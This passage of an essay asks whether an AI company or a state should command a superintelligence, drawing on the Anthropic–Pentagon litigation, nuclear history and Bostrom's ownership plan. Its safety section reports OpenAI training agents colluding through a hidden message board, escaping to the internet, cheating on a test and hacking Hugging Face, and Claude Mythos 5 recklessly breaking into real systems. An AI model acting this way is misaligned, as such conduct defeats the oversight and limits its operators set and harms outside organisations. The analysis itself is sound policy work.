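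Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company did not fit the law at issue, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Some of the strongest evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials also went on discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

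The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.) On his reading of the law, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Anthropic said it could not switch off a model it had delivered, but the court answered that the Pentagon would keep needing new versions and that Anthropic would shape each of them.

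Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she read "manipulate" as requiring deceit or subversion, and did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On the other side, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

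The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but it disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating for speech, while the appeals court found that it was reacting to a refused contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Without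 waiting for the case to end, the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other companies' models by September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### The will to refuse and the power to refuse

Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it still kept both limits. This shows that it was willing to refuse, and it is better evidence than a charter or mission statement because it shows what a safety-focused company did when its principles were expensive.

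It is evidence of a narrow kind of restraint, though. By Amodei's account, Claude was already in use for "combat support operations". One of the two limits protected Americans from their own government, which had little to do with war. The other rested on a judgement that the weapons weren't ready and that nobody had worked out how to oversee them. The dispute therefore offers little evidence that a company would be reluctant to use force at all.

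Anthropic was willing to refuse the military, but it could do little more than decline to sell. Military officers had told Amodei that losing Claude would set them back six months, a year or longer, so the refusal did have an effect, though it would have had a far greater one if OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused. Even the protection Anthropic did get came from the state's judges and constitution, and a company in a country without independent courts would not have had it. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

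Some of the government's case would disappear if the AI were an obedient superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". An obedient system would work the way its commander wants, so the two sides would only have to settle who commands it, and this dispute has already set off a quarrel over whether that should be unelected executives or elected officials.

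The dispute is also a poor guide to how a company would act if it controlled a superintelligence, because Anthropic was only a supplier. Its limits covered just two uses, and Hegseth treated even those as an intolerable intrusion. A company that controlled a superintelligence could keep the Pentagon from using it without relying on a contract. The outcome would then depend on which uses the company was willing to refuse, and on whether it kept refusing for longer than Google kept its pledge.

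### Whether rivals would feel safer

The Chinese or Russian government might, in theory, prefer that an American company, rather than the Pentagon, have a superintelligence. The company has no territorial claims or historical grievances, and it wants foreign customers.

Governments don't seem to reason this way about each other's companies. The US has restricted the telecoms maker Huawei and the antivirus firm Kaspersky largely because it fears that the Chinese and Russian states could use them. Amodei cited Kaspersky, with its suspected ties to the Russian government, as an example of the sort of company the supply-chain label is for. Kaspersky is a private business too, and if that doesn't reassure Americans, Russians have little reason to be reassured by Anthropic's private ownership. Anyone in Beijing who followed the events of February would have seen the American defence secretary threaten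 to compel one laboratory by law, and another laboratory agree three days later to put its models on classified networks. They would naturally conclude that the American government can probably get whatever an American company builds.

If the company were instead truly independent of Washington, rival states would face an actor with no embassy, no hotline and no history of behaviour in a crisis. It could not join an arms control treaty, since only states do that. If its system could disarm every military on earth, its charter would not reassure rival states. They would still have to plan for what the system could do, because intentions can change faster than defences. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes to protect itself look to others like preparations for attack.

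A rival might even be more willing to attack a company than a state. Any government that considers bombing a US military base knows it would mean war with the United States. Sabotaging the data centre of a firm that has fallen out with its own government is less clearly an act of war, and a frightened state might risk it in the hope of avoiding retaliation.

### What states did with nuclear weapons

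States' record with nuclear weapons is the closest thing to direct evidence of how they would treat another weapon that could destroy a country, and both sides of the debate can cite it.

The United States was a democracy under a civilian president when it dropped atomic bombs on Japan, and no enemy could retaliate with one. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, and dropped another on Nagasaki three days after that. Estimates of the deaths by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000, and most of the dead were civilians.

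The scientists who built the atomic bomb disagreed about whether to use it. In June 1945 a group of them in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate it on uninhabited ground first, and in July seventy scientists signed a petition asking the president not to use it unless Japan had refused clear terms. The petition never reached him. The government formally consulted four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. These four were the closest to power, and they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan. So the people who understood the weapon best were not reliably less willing to use it than politicians were. This history is relevant to AI companies because their founders often compare themselves with those scientists.

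The American government's record improved after Nagasaki. Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission. During the Korean War Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend the fighting into China, and used no nuclear weapons.

The US was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some very clever people outside the government thought it should exploit its monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell talked of threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack. The government did neither, partly because its lead was large but not decisive. It had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe.

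In 1946 the US also offered to give up the monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous nuclear facility in the world. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators, and the US would have surrendered its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union saw no reason to trust the Americans in the meantime. It wanted them to disarm first and would not give up its veto, and the plan failed. Historians still argue about how sincere the offer was, but it shows how hard it is to hand over a lead safely. A company that promised to share its superintelligence once the world was ready would also be asking others to trust it until then.

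Later agreements did better. The nuclear powers limited testing in 1963 and the spread of weapons in 1968, and from the 1970s the Americans and Soviets capped and then cut their arsenals. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

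No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than eighty years, although nine states have them, including some brutal dictatorships. That is a better record than most people in 1945 would have predicted, and no company has a comparable one because no company has held such a weapon. But fear of retaliation must explain much of this restraint, and a state with a decisive advantage would have nobody to fear. A nuclear power faced no nuclear rival only from 1945 to 1949, when the United States bombed two Japanese cities and then did not use the weapon again. The peace since then has also depended on a standing threat to kill millions of people. If militarism includes readiness to threaten force, nuclear states have been militaristic the whole time, though they have been fairly careful with their weapons.

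### The military work that comes with command

The main objection to the premise is that AI companies, though fairly peaceful now, would not stay that way. A company can avoid war because a state does the fighting for it. Police guard the streets around its offices, and an air force deters the bombing of its data centres. A company that controlled a superintelligence would need that protection far more, because every major government would have a reason to steal or destroy the system.

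If the company keeps relying on its host government for protection, the forces guarding its buildings could also seize them, and officials would soon consider doing so if the company refused them something. To keep its command through a serious disagreement with Washington, the company would have to be able to protect itself from Washington. It would then need to take on the duties of a state's defence ministry, including surveillance, secure sites, some means of resisting armed men, and people or machines to plan its defence.

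A company that built superintelligence first would keep its lead only until a rival caught up. The usual argument for putting a careful company in command is that the others are careless. If so, the company can hardly let them finish their own systems. It might buy them out, persuade them, or offer them a share of the benefits, and with a superintelligence's help those offers could be very good. But some of the rivals would be state laboratories, and at least one government would presumably refuse. The company would then have to choose between tolerating a project it believes could be catastrophic and stopping it by sabotage or force.

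A company with a decisive advantage would also have a security policy on other countries' wars, whether or not anyone there wanted one. When one country invades another today, an AI company can put out a statement and continue its business, but a company with a decisive advantage could end the invasion, and everyone would know it. Helping the victim would be a military intervention, and doing nothing would let the invader win when the company could have prevented it.

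A company has become a military power before, though over a much longer time. The East India Company, which Amodei cites as a warning, set out to trade in spices and cloth. It hired guards for its warehouses, fought its competitors and the local rulers, and by the early nineteenth century had about a quarter of a million soldiers.

Defenders of the company can answer that a superintelligence would do these tasks, such as protecting a data centre or disabling a rival's computers, without killing anyone. That would be much better than ordinary war. But a government whose missiles and laboratories had been disabled would rightly see this as a use of force, and it might retaliate with whatever weapons still worked.

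Proponents can also argue that an organisation that starts without generals would do military work more reluctantly than one that has always had them. This seems the most defensible part of the premise, and Anthropic's two refusals give it some support. But the work would change the company. It would have to recruit people skilled in intelligence and defence and give them authority, while the employees most opposed to such work would be the most likely to leave. Those who stayed and objected would have less influence than Google's staff had in 2018, because Google needed its engineers and a company with an obedient superintelligence could do without most of its own.

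## Whether a company would be more technically competent

A company would need technical skill if it had to guard its own data centres and hold back its rivals. Its supporters think it would be more competent than a state, but competence here includes at least four skills: building a superintelligence, making it safe, protecting it from theft, and judging what to use it for. A firm can be the best in the world at training AI systems and still have poor security, or no idea how a foreign government will react when that government's laboratories stop working, yet people often treat a lead in building as proof of good judgement.

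### Building the system

Companies are well ahead of governments at building AI. They employ most of the leading researchers, control most of the computing power, and know about methods and failed experiments that nobody publishes. Anthropic guards this knowledge closely. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A government laboratory that started from published papers would lack the same information.

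The US government has little AI expertise of its own. Its AI testing body, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, or about $10 million every eighty minutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget higher, at $15 million, and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI plan assigns it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version, at $67–155 million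 a year plus setup costs.

Britain has done much better with a smaller economy. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. It also points out that the documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's attack team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

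Neither body has the budget to train a leading AI model, and neither is supposed to. But the difference between them suggests that the American centre is weak largely because the US government has chosen to spend so little on it.

Governments have started late before, as with the atomic bomb project, whose early delays Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, and the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only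 that December. Szilard thought the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year.

If AI systems start to improve each other quickly, a year's delay could be decisive, so this history counts against the state as a builder. It also shows that a government can move fast once it is convinced, since the US tested a bomb less than four years after it began in earnest. Aschenbrenner tells the story to make this second point. He expects the government to get involved late and clumsily and then take over, and he predicted some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But Szilard and Fermi had the knowledge and needed the state's money, while today's companies have both, so they can get much further before any official has to take an interest.

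A government that only wants to command the system has an easier job than one that wants to build it. It can let companies build the system and step in before it becomes too powerful to take over. But to know when to step in, the government needs people who understand what the companies are doing. An American president who relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for this might well find out too late.

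### Making it safe

If we assume that a superintelligence will obey, the hardest part of safety work is already done. Its operator must still run it carefully, notice when something has gone wrong, and stop in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble with this in 2026, while running much weaker systems.

In May, AI agents in training at OpenAI started leaving each other messages in an internal software store, and some found a way onto the internet, which they were not supposed to reach. An internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed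 hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were back on the internet a day later.

By 13 July the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' records. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored.

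Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected the two events the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

Some of this was an engineering failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work. But people at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, and the company admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or grasp what it meant. Any large organisation can fail to pass a warning to its leaders, and skill in machine learning does little to prevent that.

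Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. The review had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

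The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in hacking exercises from the same outside firm. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave it a real connection. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.

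In July Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this bad.

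The companies' incidents do not show that a state would have done better. The UK's testers reported an incident of their own on 4 August. They had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The companies had several incidents and the government had one, but the companies run vastly more tests, so the difference is weak evidence of relative skill.

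The companies were also fairly open about their mistakes, more so than the American testing centre has been about its findings. OpenAI published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident. Still, both companies decided what outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June, and everything the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Anthropic has promised METR much wider access to its incidents, initially for eight weeks.

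People outside the companies can also judge safety well if they can see the evidence. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that its models might automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR belongs to neither a company nor a state, and either could ask for its help.

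### Keeping thieves away from it

Theft is more dangerous if a superintelligence is obedient, as assumed here, because a stolen one would obey the thief. A thief would steal it by copying the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system and ignore the original owner's safety rules.

Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably can't prevent superintelligence from being stolen. He expects stealing it to become Chinese intelligence's top priority once governments see that it will decide the military balance. To prevent theft, a laboratory would need to vet its staff as spy agencies do, monitor them constantly, have them work in sealed rooms, limit their freedom to leave, and physically protect its data centres. Companies can do some of this, but he thinks doing all of it requires help from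 the intelligence services and infrastructure that only a government can provide. He considers security alone a sufficient reason for a government project, and says most private companies have not taken the problem seriously.

Events in July 2026 support Aschenbrenner's view that the defences were weak. Axios reported that on the 19th, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool. These agents were already running on OpenAI's machines, so they were more like a disloyal employee, another threat Aschenbrenner worries about, than a foreign hacker. They also rarely tried to deceive people in the week that the outside investigators studied, whereas a professional spy would try much harder to stay hidden.

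Anthropic has had a different kind of leak. It withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but Hart reports in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that outsiders apparently got access anyway. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, since the company can shut the intruder out again. It is still a poor sign in a company that had so heavily emphasized restricting access.

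But Aschenbrenner shows only that a company would struggle to keep secrets, and states have struggled too. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and the army's backing, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which copied it for its first test. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records on about 21.5 million people from the files it used for background checks.

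The state's real advantage is its legal powers. It can jail spies, run agents inside a foreign intelligence service to learn what that service is targeting, and threaten retaliation. A company could get much of this benefit by cooperating with the state's intelligence services while keeping control of the system, although the people guarding the system would then also be well placed to seize it. The superintelligence could also help by finding weaknesses in its own defences before anyone else does. That help would not be available in the months just before the superintelligence is finished, when its weights are already worth stealing but people still have to build the defences.

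### Judging what to use it for

People who build a technology often see what it will be able to do before anyone else does. Szilard was right about the bomb while officials were still dismissing it, and AI researchers were right about much that governments ignored. Knowing what a system can do is part of judgement, because a commander without that knowledge can't foresee what an order will lead to.

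Technical competence doesn't settle what to do, though. Szilard and Fermi worked together on the first reactor and understood the physics about as well as anyone alive. Yet Szilard drafted the petition asking the president for restraint, while Fermi was one of the four advisers who endorsed using the bomb. They disagreed about how Japan would respond, what a demonstration would achieve, and what the deaths should be weighed against, none of which they could resolve with nuclear physics.

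Aschenbrenner gives an example of the decisions he expects. Safety tests on the next system look ambiguous, and three months' delay would make them clearer, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. An AI company is the best judge of the test results. It has little idea how reliable the intelligence is, or what China would do if the Americans proposed a joint pause. A government has the opposite problem. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks that leaving it to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best". (He also thinks that only a government has a sane chain of command, but that concerns who could check the commander, not who has more skill.)

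So the company's advantage in judgement is limited to questions about the system itself, and even excellent judgement would not be enough to give it the right to decide. The company could also lose that advantage if the people who can interpret the test results went to work for somebody else.

### Hiring the missing skills

States have long bought technical skill without giving up command. During the Manhattan Project, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, directed the whole effort, and the president decided whether to use the bomb. Boeing built the B-29 bomber during the same war, and Aschenbrenner notes that the B-29 programme cost more than the atomic bomb. He thinks AI laboratories could end up in a similar position, perhaps in a joint venture with the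 government and the big cloud companies, and that outright nationalization may be unnecessary. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* finds that federal AI contracts have already grown significantly.

Governments can also hire people directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from the leading labs. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who runs its attack team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. A hundred such people are enough to test what companies build, but building a rival system would take far more people and computers.

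A state can acquire a finished model more quickly than the ability to build the next one, though the Pentagon still needed about seven months to replace most of its classified use of Claude with other companies' models. The ability to build the next model belongs to teams who have worked together for years and would have to agree to move. Some of their members would refuse to work for the military, as some of Google's engineers did. A contract avoids most of these problems by leaving the team at the company and letting the state direct its work.

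A company can also hire, and former diplomats, lawyers and generals are easier to find than good AI researchers. But an ambassador is effective partly because other governments know that the country will keep its ambassador's promises, and a company that hires a retired ambassador doesn't gain that country's backing. It can hire former spies, but they no longer have the legal authority to tap phones. An engineer who moves to a government laboratory can do nearly everything he did before, provided that the laboratory has the computers. Technical skill therefore transfers to the state more completely than the state's skills transfer to the company, which is a problem for anyone who wants the company in command because of what its engineers know.

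An obedient superintelligence would narrow the gap in competence by supplying skills that each side lacked. It could design its own successor, repair a network's defences, draft a treaty, and predict how a foreign cabinet would respond to an ultimatum, equally well for a company or a state. A minister who had never written code could ask it what an order would do and get a clearer answer than any engineer could give today. The company's know-how would matter most in the first days or weeks, while the commander was still learning what to ask. A state could keep the company's staff on as operators during that period.

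The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June had an accurate alarm and had traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. Although a superintelligence would give better warnings, a chief executive or president determined to go ahead could ignore them or order it to stop giving them.

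## Whether a company would serve the whole world

Whoever controls a superintelligence has to decide whose losses matter, even if they heed every warning. Supporters of the company say it would be more global than a state. They might mean that it would give weight to the interests of people everywhere, let them use the system, or share the gains with them. It could do any one of these without the others. For example, a company could use a superintelligence to design a malaria vaccine and give it away in every country, while letting nobody outside California use the system. Or it could sell access everywhere and keep all the profit.

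### Why a company might look further than a state

Governments answer to their own citizens. An American president who gave a Nigerian's life the same weight as an American's would probably lose the next election, and many voters would feel betrayed. States sometimes help foreigners on a huge scale. PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme that began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives by the US government's count, mostly in Africa. But in January 2025 a new administration froze most foreign aid, which disrupted treatment for African patients who had no vote in the United States.

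AI companies describe their duties more broadly than states do. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic says its purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic also has customers in most countries, employs foreigners, and has investors that include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. If it openly favoured Americans, it could lose sales, recruits and capital elsewhere.

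These ties mostly help people who have money or rare skills. A farmer in Chad who will never buy a subscription has no more influence over Anthropic than over Congress. Humanity also can't enforce a company's promise to it. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation in May at $965 billion, so 2% would cost about $19 billion. The threshold falls to $2 million of shares once a company is listed on a stock exchange.

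### Bostrom's plan for a company the world can own

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants foreigners to be able to own part of the company that develops AGI, so that they don't have to rely only on its promises. In his open global investment model, a US company, which he calls AGI Corp, sells shares on the stock market to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world. Even rival powers may invest, with each country limited to perhaps 20%.

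In Bostrom's illustration, a share would carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, or key parties such as the founders, could hold the others. He would like both votes and profits to be spread widely, but the design would let founders with 1% of the shares cast about 91% of the votes, if their shares carried 1,000 votes each and everyone else's carried one.

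Foreigners won't invest much if they expect the US government to seize the company, so the next step is to protect them from expropriation. The government would promise not to nationalize AGI Corp, tax it punitively, or make foreigners sell. The company could keep data centres and copies of its model weights abroad. A group of countries could hold cryptographic keys that let any two-thirds of them halt the data centres if the United States broke these promises. Powerful Americans who owned shares would also have a selfish reason to oppose a seizure.

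The company would also strengthen its governance, with a board that meets more often than usual and has its own resources for oversight. Ideally, charities with a duty to all of humanity would own a large part of it. The host government would set the rules. It could ban unsafe products, vet technical staff to guard against espionage, and stop work on more advanced models until the company met its safety standards.

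Bostrom argues that a company with shareholders around the world would be fairer than a nationalized project. A project that belonged only to Americans would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership.

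The difference is small, and both figures rest on favorable assumptions. An American project might escape democratic control, as Bostrom himself points out, and founders and early investors hold far larger stakes in the leading AI companies than they would in an average listed firm. His argument is more convincing without the numbers, as the simple point that foreigners can buy shares in a company but can't vote in American elections.

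### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares the plan with three precedents that others have proposed copying. A new Manhattan Project would need massive public funding, and only the government would have to approve its actions, whereas in his model the company and the government would each have a veto.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to a group of mostly European states. Bostrom accepts that an AGI project like this could be fairer than an American one, and more acceptable to the great powers. But he thinks governments would take a long time to set it up, and that an international staff would make it hard to keep secrets. CERN hasn't had to keep its physics secret, because it publishes it.

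Intelsat, the satellite consortium, comes closest to Bostrom's own plan. Member countries had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the network and their use of it. But private investors could not join, and the Soviet Union still built a rival network. Bostrom admits that other countries might prefer a consortium like Intelsat to an American company, partly because a joint project of governments seems more dignified, and partly because the United States would tax the company's profits first.

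In a later version of the paper, Bostrom adds a legal argument for the company. During World War II, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. But in 1946 Congress ended the cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. American courts won't enforce even a ratified treaty if Congress later passes a law that contradicts it. Property is better protected, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for any property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation.

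Compensation would protect the investors' money but not their influence. If the United States took over AGI Corp at a fair price, a Kenyan pension fund that had invested would be paid for its stake but would lose its say over what the superintelligence did.

### What the critics say

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected to the rewards it would legitimize for the founders and early investors of AGI companies. He thinks these people have made the world less safe, and finds it hard to accept a plan that leaves them with extra influence over the future or an enormous fortune. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to contribute to the danger. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to confiscate money from people who followed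 the existing rules. He suggested higher taxes instead, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion.

Another commenter worried about power that doesn't pass through a company's accounts, because the people who build a superintelligence could make it favour them over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too, and that the comparison may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. But the commenter's objection is much stronger if the superintelligence is obedient. Shareholders have power because managers, banks and courts act on their votes, and someone whose superintelligence gave them a decisive advantage could ignore all of them. Forethought similarly objects that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power.

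Others asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom said that a company there would count as an example of his model only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable property rights. Asked about a company that tried to take over the world with its AGI, he said that the host government could watch the company closely and stop it.

That answer depends on a government that is still stronger than the company. So Bostrom's model, though it is the most developed case for keeping AGI in private hands, doesn't support putting a company above all states. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence, and expects that later arrangements may have to be quite different. The model's use of foreign data centres and foreign-held keys would also make it harder for Washington not only to rob the investors, but to stop the company if it became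 dangerous.

### The order to cut off foreigners

Bostrom foresaw that a host government might restrict foreign sales of the most capable AI, which it could do without taking any ownership of the company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and gave a few trusted security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a recall of a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

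The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Officials might still have had good reason to be careful with a possible hacking tool, and any attacks would have harmed foreigners too. But the order restricted access by nationality rather than risk, so it barred a hospital in Leeds from using Fable 5 and would have let an American criminal continue.

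Amodei had reportedly resisted an earlier request to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he complied with the order the day it arrived. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing and research. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

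Britain, one of America's closest allies, could do little about this. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the prime minister's office spent a weekend asking for an exemption, and that Washington put the odds at "zero chance". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that in July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could take away key technologies. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, called for "a realistic plan to achieve sovereign capabilities in critical areas", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of how losing the best models would affect Britain's economy and security, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Lumenova AI's *UK Assesses Cost of Losing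 Frontier AI Access* (2026).

The trouble continued after Fable 5 came back. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Dacombe (2026) writes in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that officials suspected that the US government was involved in such decisions. A month later, Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that, according to *The Telegraph*, the White House had dropped a block on British officials testing advanced American models.

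Anthropic wanted foreigners to have Fable 5, said so publicly, and restored their access in under three weeks. That is some evidence that the company was more globally minded than its government. But Anthropic worked out the terms of that access with Washington, and no other government had a part in setting them. A superintelligence would matter far more to American security than Fable 5 did, so a company that wanted to share one with the world should expect a much firmer order from Washington.

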